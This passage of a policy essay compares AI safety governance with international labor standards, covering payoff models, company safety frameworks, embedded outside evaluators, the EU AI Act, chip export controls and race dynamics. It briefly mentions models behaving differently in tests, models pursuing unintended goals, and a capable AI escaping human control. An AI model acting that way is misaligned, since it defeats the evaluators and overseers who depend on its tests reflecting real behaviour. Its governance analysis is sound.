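Making safety cheaper can also solve the problem. If no business is at stake and upgrading costs 25 instead of 40, each country gains 5 by upgrading alone. This supports the proposal in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that rival companies work together on safety research. A country also wouldn't need a treaty if customers preferred safe products so strongly that upgrading won it business worth more than 10.

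Safety in the leading countries also benefits the rest of the world, which complicates any bargain between them. Suppose the benefit of 60 from each upgrade is split equally among A, B and everyone else. If both upgrade, each gets 20 from its own safety and 20 from its rival's, and pays 40. They gain nothing and have no reason to agree, although other countries would gain 40. An agreement between the United States and China alone might therefore require too little safety of both.

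### How the two fields differ

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds AI harder to control on all eight features examined. The comparison with the labor cases is more mixed. The last column of the table below is an inference from those cases, not a finding by Dasdan or Bengio and colleagues.

| Feature | Labor | Advanced AI | Does it favor AI standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
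| Detection | A laboratory could find white phosphorus in a match, but auditors often missed locked exits | Models can behave differently in tests; large data centers are easier to find | Mostly no |
| Cheap safe substitute | Available for matches, but not for unsafe buildings | No method can guarantee that a model avoids a particular harm | No |
| Number of producers | About 5,000 garment factories in Bangladesh alone | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese | Yes |
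| Mobility | Buyers can move orders within weeks | Data centers stay where they are, but a finished model can go anywhere | Partly |
| Who is harmed | Mainly workers | Users and the public, at home and abroad | Partly |
| Speed | Factory dangers change little over decades | Models improve from month to month | No |
| Learning from disaster | Many reforms followed fires and collapses | Possible after small failures, perhaps not after the worst | Not for the worst harms |

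The clearest advantage is that there are few producers, but Dasdan disputes this, saying that falling costs let more and more developers compete. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Both can be right, because a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach even as the leading models get more expensive to train. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. Governments can therefore bargain with a handful of companies over the newest dangers, but only for a limited time before many other developers can create the same dangers.

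Inspectors can check some of what developers are doing, because training the largest models takes many specialized chips, which they can count, and a lot of electricity, which they can measure. Dasdan therefore goes too far in calling verification impossible. But high electricity use doesn't show what a data center is doing, and rules that apply only above a certain amount of training miss models that improve by using more computing power when they answer questions. Inspectors most need to know whether a model is dangerous, which is harder to establish than whether a match contains phosphorus.

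*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable and assigned the most responsibility to developers, governments and standards bodies. Factory workers are similarly exposed to risks for which factory owners are responsible. But the people exposed to AI include voters in the countries that train the models, so politicians may be more willing to protect them than to protect seamstresses abroad.

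The greatest difference is in what can be done after a failure. The Accord came only after Rana Plaza, and its engineers knew from that collapse what to look for. Abiri argues that nobody could recall or repair a highly capable AI system that had escaped human control, so the rules have to come first. Biologists set a precedent for acting early in 1975, when they paused some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms and agreed on safety rules before any known accident. Unlike AI developers, they did not have investors waiting for a product.

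### Labor tools and their AI counterparts

Companies and governments have already adopted AI versions of several labor tools, and others exist as proposals.

| Labor tool | AI counterpart | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | A company's own safety framework | Mainly the company |
| Social audit | Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | The company decides what to do about their findings |
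| National labor law | The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, China's rules for generative AI | Regulators in each place |
| Trade sanction | Export licenses for advanced chips | The exporting government |
| Social clause | Certification of countries (proposed) | Governments that join |
| Labor convention | A treaty that starts once the main countries have joined (proposed) | Its members |

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most contain conditional promises, such as adding security and monitoring before releasing a model if tests suggest that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under its framework, Meta will not release a model in its "high" risk category and will stop developing one in its "critical" category.

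Like private codes, these frameworks differ between companies, and each company can revise its own. The 2025 revisions covered additional risks, including harmful manipulation and models that pursue unintended goals. A company under pressure could also weaken its promises, as the chocolate companies did when they missed their deadlines. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary AI commitments unevenly.

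Outside testers have sometimes had only a few days to examine a model before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

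These are better terms than most social auditors get. But each company still chooses which evaluators get access, so they, like auditors, could lose work by being strict. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, as in the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

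The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets rules on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed a code of practice for complying with it. The Act's highest fines are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This makes a company's promises easier to check, but a disclosure rule does not by itself set a minimum level of safety.

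Laws of this kind are vulnerable to the competition argument. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that state rules would help China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says more generally that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a single state's borders.

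A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Chip controls give governments strong leverage because developers need many chips and few companies can make them. But this rule depends on who uses the chips, not on how safely those users work. It may slow Chinese developers, but it gives them no reason to become safer, because they can't obtain a license simply by adopting better safety practices. Exporters likewise can't escape the 2026 forced labor tariffs by treating workers better.

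In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed that an international organization certify countries whose AI oversight met a common standard. Members would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This would give countries outside the scheme a reason to join, as the match treaty's import ban did. The ILO's experience suggests that certifiers may give countries credit for laws they do not enforce. A scheme could reduce that risk by also inspecting individual developers, as the United States and Mexico do with factories.

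A treaty could instead take effect only once all the leading countries had ratified it. No country would then have to upgrade before the others, as Belgium feared it would with matches. But once the treaty was in effect, a country that secretly broke it would still gain 10 + *x*, so the treaty would need inspections and penalties.

Large customers could promote a minimum safety standard without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues describe how inventories of the components in a piece of software became common after the US government began to require them from its suppliers. Governments and big companies could likewise buy AI only from developers that met a shared standard, much as the Accord's brands agreed to buy only from factories that made repairs. This would not reach developers that did not need those customers, a limitation the Accord shared.

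### Would rivalry or secrecy defeat a standard?

American officials and AI companies often say that safety rules would let China win. Abiri replies that this argument assumes a lead would last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning would make a country safer. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A lead that small is a poor reason to give up safety rules, but a few months of testing could also be enough to lose it.

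Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed too. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot while regulators completed its assessment. The requirement refutes the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but the wait shows that rules can slow developers down. Abiri argues that good regulation can save time, and points out that the median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms. That comparison shows that an efficient regulator is faster than a slow one, but it doesn't show that regulation is faster than having no regulator.

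The security argument is strongest where governments fear military defeat. In the game, *x* would then represent survival instead of sales, and no realistic penalty could exceed it. Dasdan points to Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier talks on limiting weapons. Countries at war are a poor guide to what rivals at peace can agree on, but the example suggests that a standard should be in place before a crisis. Even hostile governments have some reason to share safety methods, since an accident by one could harm the other.

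Open-weight models pose a different kind of problem because anyone can download and run them, users can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't take back the copies. Unregistered workshops similarly escape labor inspectors, but a workshop needs materials, workers and new orders, whereas one release can supply the whole world. Openness also helps outside researchers find and fix flaws. A standard for these models would have to apply before release, because little can be done afterwards.

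Leading companies use internal models that are more capable than those they sell. This secrecy limits every tool that works through sales, such as an import ban or a buyers' agreement, because these tools do not reach models that outsiders cannot buy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their capabilities. Evaluators inside the companies could help, but only if governments trusted them enough to share findings with a rival country.

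### Would standards protect the leading companies?

Wasi and colleagues warn that technical standards can shut out small firms when the largest companies shape them or when compliance is expensive. Suppose a rule requires model testing that costs $20 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it would eliminate competitors. Abiri acknowledges that American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis burdened small banks the most.

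Exempting small developers would reduce that burden, but it would be unsafe if they can build equally dangerous models. A better exemption would depend on what a model can do, which is harder to measure than revenue. Governments could also pay for testing or make companies share safety methods, as Britain did with the patent on safe matches.

### What if there is no race?

People discuss a race to the bottom on AI safety more confidently than the evidence supports. Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks, and put the chance that they would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent on average. But these are opinions about the future, not measurements of what developers have done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely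 to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. If real developers behave this way, a standard that covers only the leaders will miss those most tempted to neglect safety. But companies may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, because they also have to consider lawsuits, employees and their reputations.

A race is not inevitable in theory either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, so much depends on whether developers recognize the danger in time.

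Even if a study like Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's found no race to the bottom among AI developers, the danger that each imposes on the others would still justify an agreement on a common standard. That justification depends on how much of the harm would fall abroad and how much it would cost to prevent.
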